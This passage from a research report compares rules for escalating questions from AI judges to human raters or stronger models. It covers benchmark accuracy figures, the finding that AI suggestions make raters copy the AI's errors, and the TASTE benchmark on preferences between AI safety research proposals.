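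Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the raters on 62.5%. Only the raters were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would therefore have been right on 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing:

- Escalate when the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- Take the answer of whichever side is more confident, after adjusting both confidence scores on training data.
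- Use both confidence scores to predict each side's chance of being right, and take the answer with the higher chance.

The first rule models only the AI. The other two also model the human raters, but they need the raters' stated confidence, so the raters have to answer every question before the system can choose. These two rules can improve accuracy, but they don't save the raters any time.

The researchers tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and type of human help. Even when they used the test data to choose the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources, though it was higher in some combinations.

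They also trained a rule that is closer to learning to defer. To predict whether people would have the advantage, it used the internal activations of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, after the model had read the question but before it answered. This rule beat both Qwen and the raters on only two of the eight datasets. On four others, its accuracy was the same as the raters', which suggests that it sent them nearly every question. It learned from only 794 questions, which may be too few to learn where people do better on such varied tasks.

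#### When help makes people copy the AI

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet with short explanations. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts and suggested answers to most of them. Each kind of help changed which questions the raters got right, but changed their overall accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

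| Questions | Without help | Sonnet's suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Those that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |

With Gemini's help, the raters' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They did better on questions that Gemini got right, but a system gains nothing by asking them those questions. The researchers didn't confirm that they assigned raters to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

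This kind of help is worse for a deferral system than the overall accuracy suggests, because it removes many of the cases that only the expert gets right. The fact-checking study avoided this problem by showing workers evidence without a verdict. Individual workers who saw evidence were right on 64.0% of the escalated sentences that the AI got wrong, about the same as the 61.5% without it.

### Why the results differ

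Without a fee, escalating a group of cases improves accuracy if the share where only the expert is right is larger than the share where only the judge is right. The table shows both shares for the three comparisons above that report enough data. It also gives the probability that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the judge's confidence is useless for finding errors.

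| Judge and expert | Only the expert right | Only the judge right | Right verdict ranked above wrong one | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV and GPT-6 on JudgeBench | 17% | 3% | 0.73 | −0.9 points |
| JEV and GPT-6 on RewardBench | 4% | 4% | 0.88 | +0.9 points |
| Sonnet and three raters on safety tasks | 13% | 16% | 0.73 | −0.3 points on average |

(The first two rows use all the pairs in each benchmark and a threshold of 0.9. The average in the last row also includes Gemini and the raters who had help.)

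On JudgeBench, GPT-6 is nearly always right when JEV is, so escalation seldom replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. A mediocre confidence signal is therefore enough to keep most of GPT-6's accuracy and save some of its fees. On RewardBench, GPT-6 is right where JEV is wrong about as often as the reverse, and the system gains because JEV's confidence predicts its errors well.

The safety tasks combine the difficulties of both. Escalating to the raters can easily make a verdict worse, and Sonnet's confidence is no better a guide than JEV's on JudgeBench. Modelling the raters might have helped, but agreement among them was an even weaker signal of whether they were right, at 0.64. Escalating the right cases could have gained nearly 13 points, but the tested rules couldn't find them.

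The fact-checking result looks more like RewardBench. In the fact-checking study, people were 7 points less accurate than the AI overall but 11 points more accurate on the low-confidence sentences. The setup was also easier in some respects, because the study covered one task and used more ratings per case, and its threshold was chosen on the test sentences. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on a mixture of tasks and applied them to two datasets that were not in the training data. They also compared each result with whichever source was better on that dataset, and a developer might not know in advance which source that is.

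### Judging research proposals

People still seem to be better than models at judging some questions that matter for AI development. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs and uses only preferences that the researchers said they held strongly.

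Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing.

If the two estimates are right, sending every pair to a researcher would prevent 17 wrong verdicts per hundred compared with using Fable 5 alone, which would be worthwhile at any fee below 0.17. A deferral rule could do better only by finding pairs on which the model is reliable. For example, a judge that is always right on one pair in five and guesses on the rest also has an accuracy of 60%. If its confidence identified the pairs it always gets right, a rule could keep its verdicts on those and send the rest to a researcher.

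Baig and colleagues left out proposals that researchers had no strong opinion about, and the human advantage may be smaller on those. The study's labels also record which proposal researchers prefer, not which one would lead to better research.
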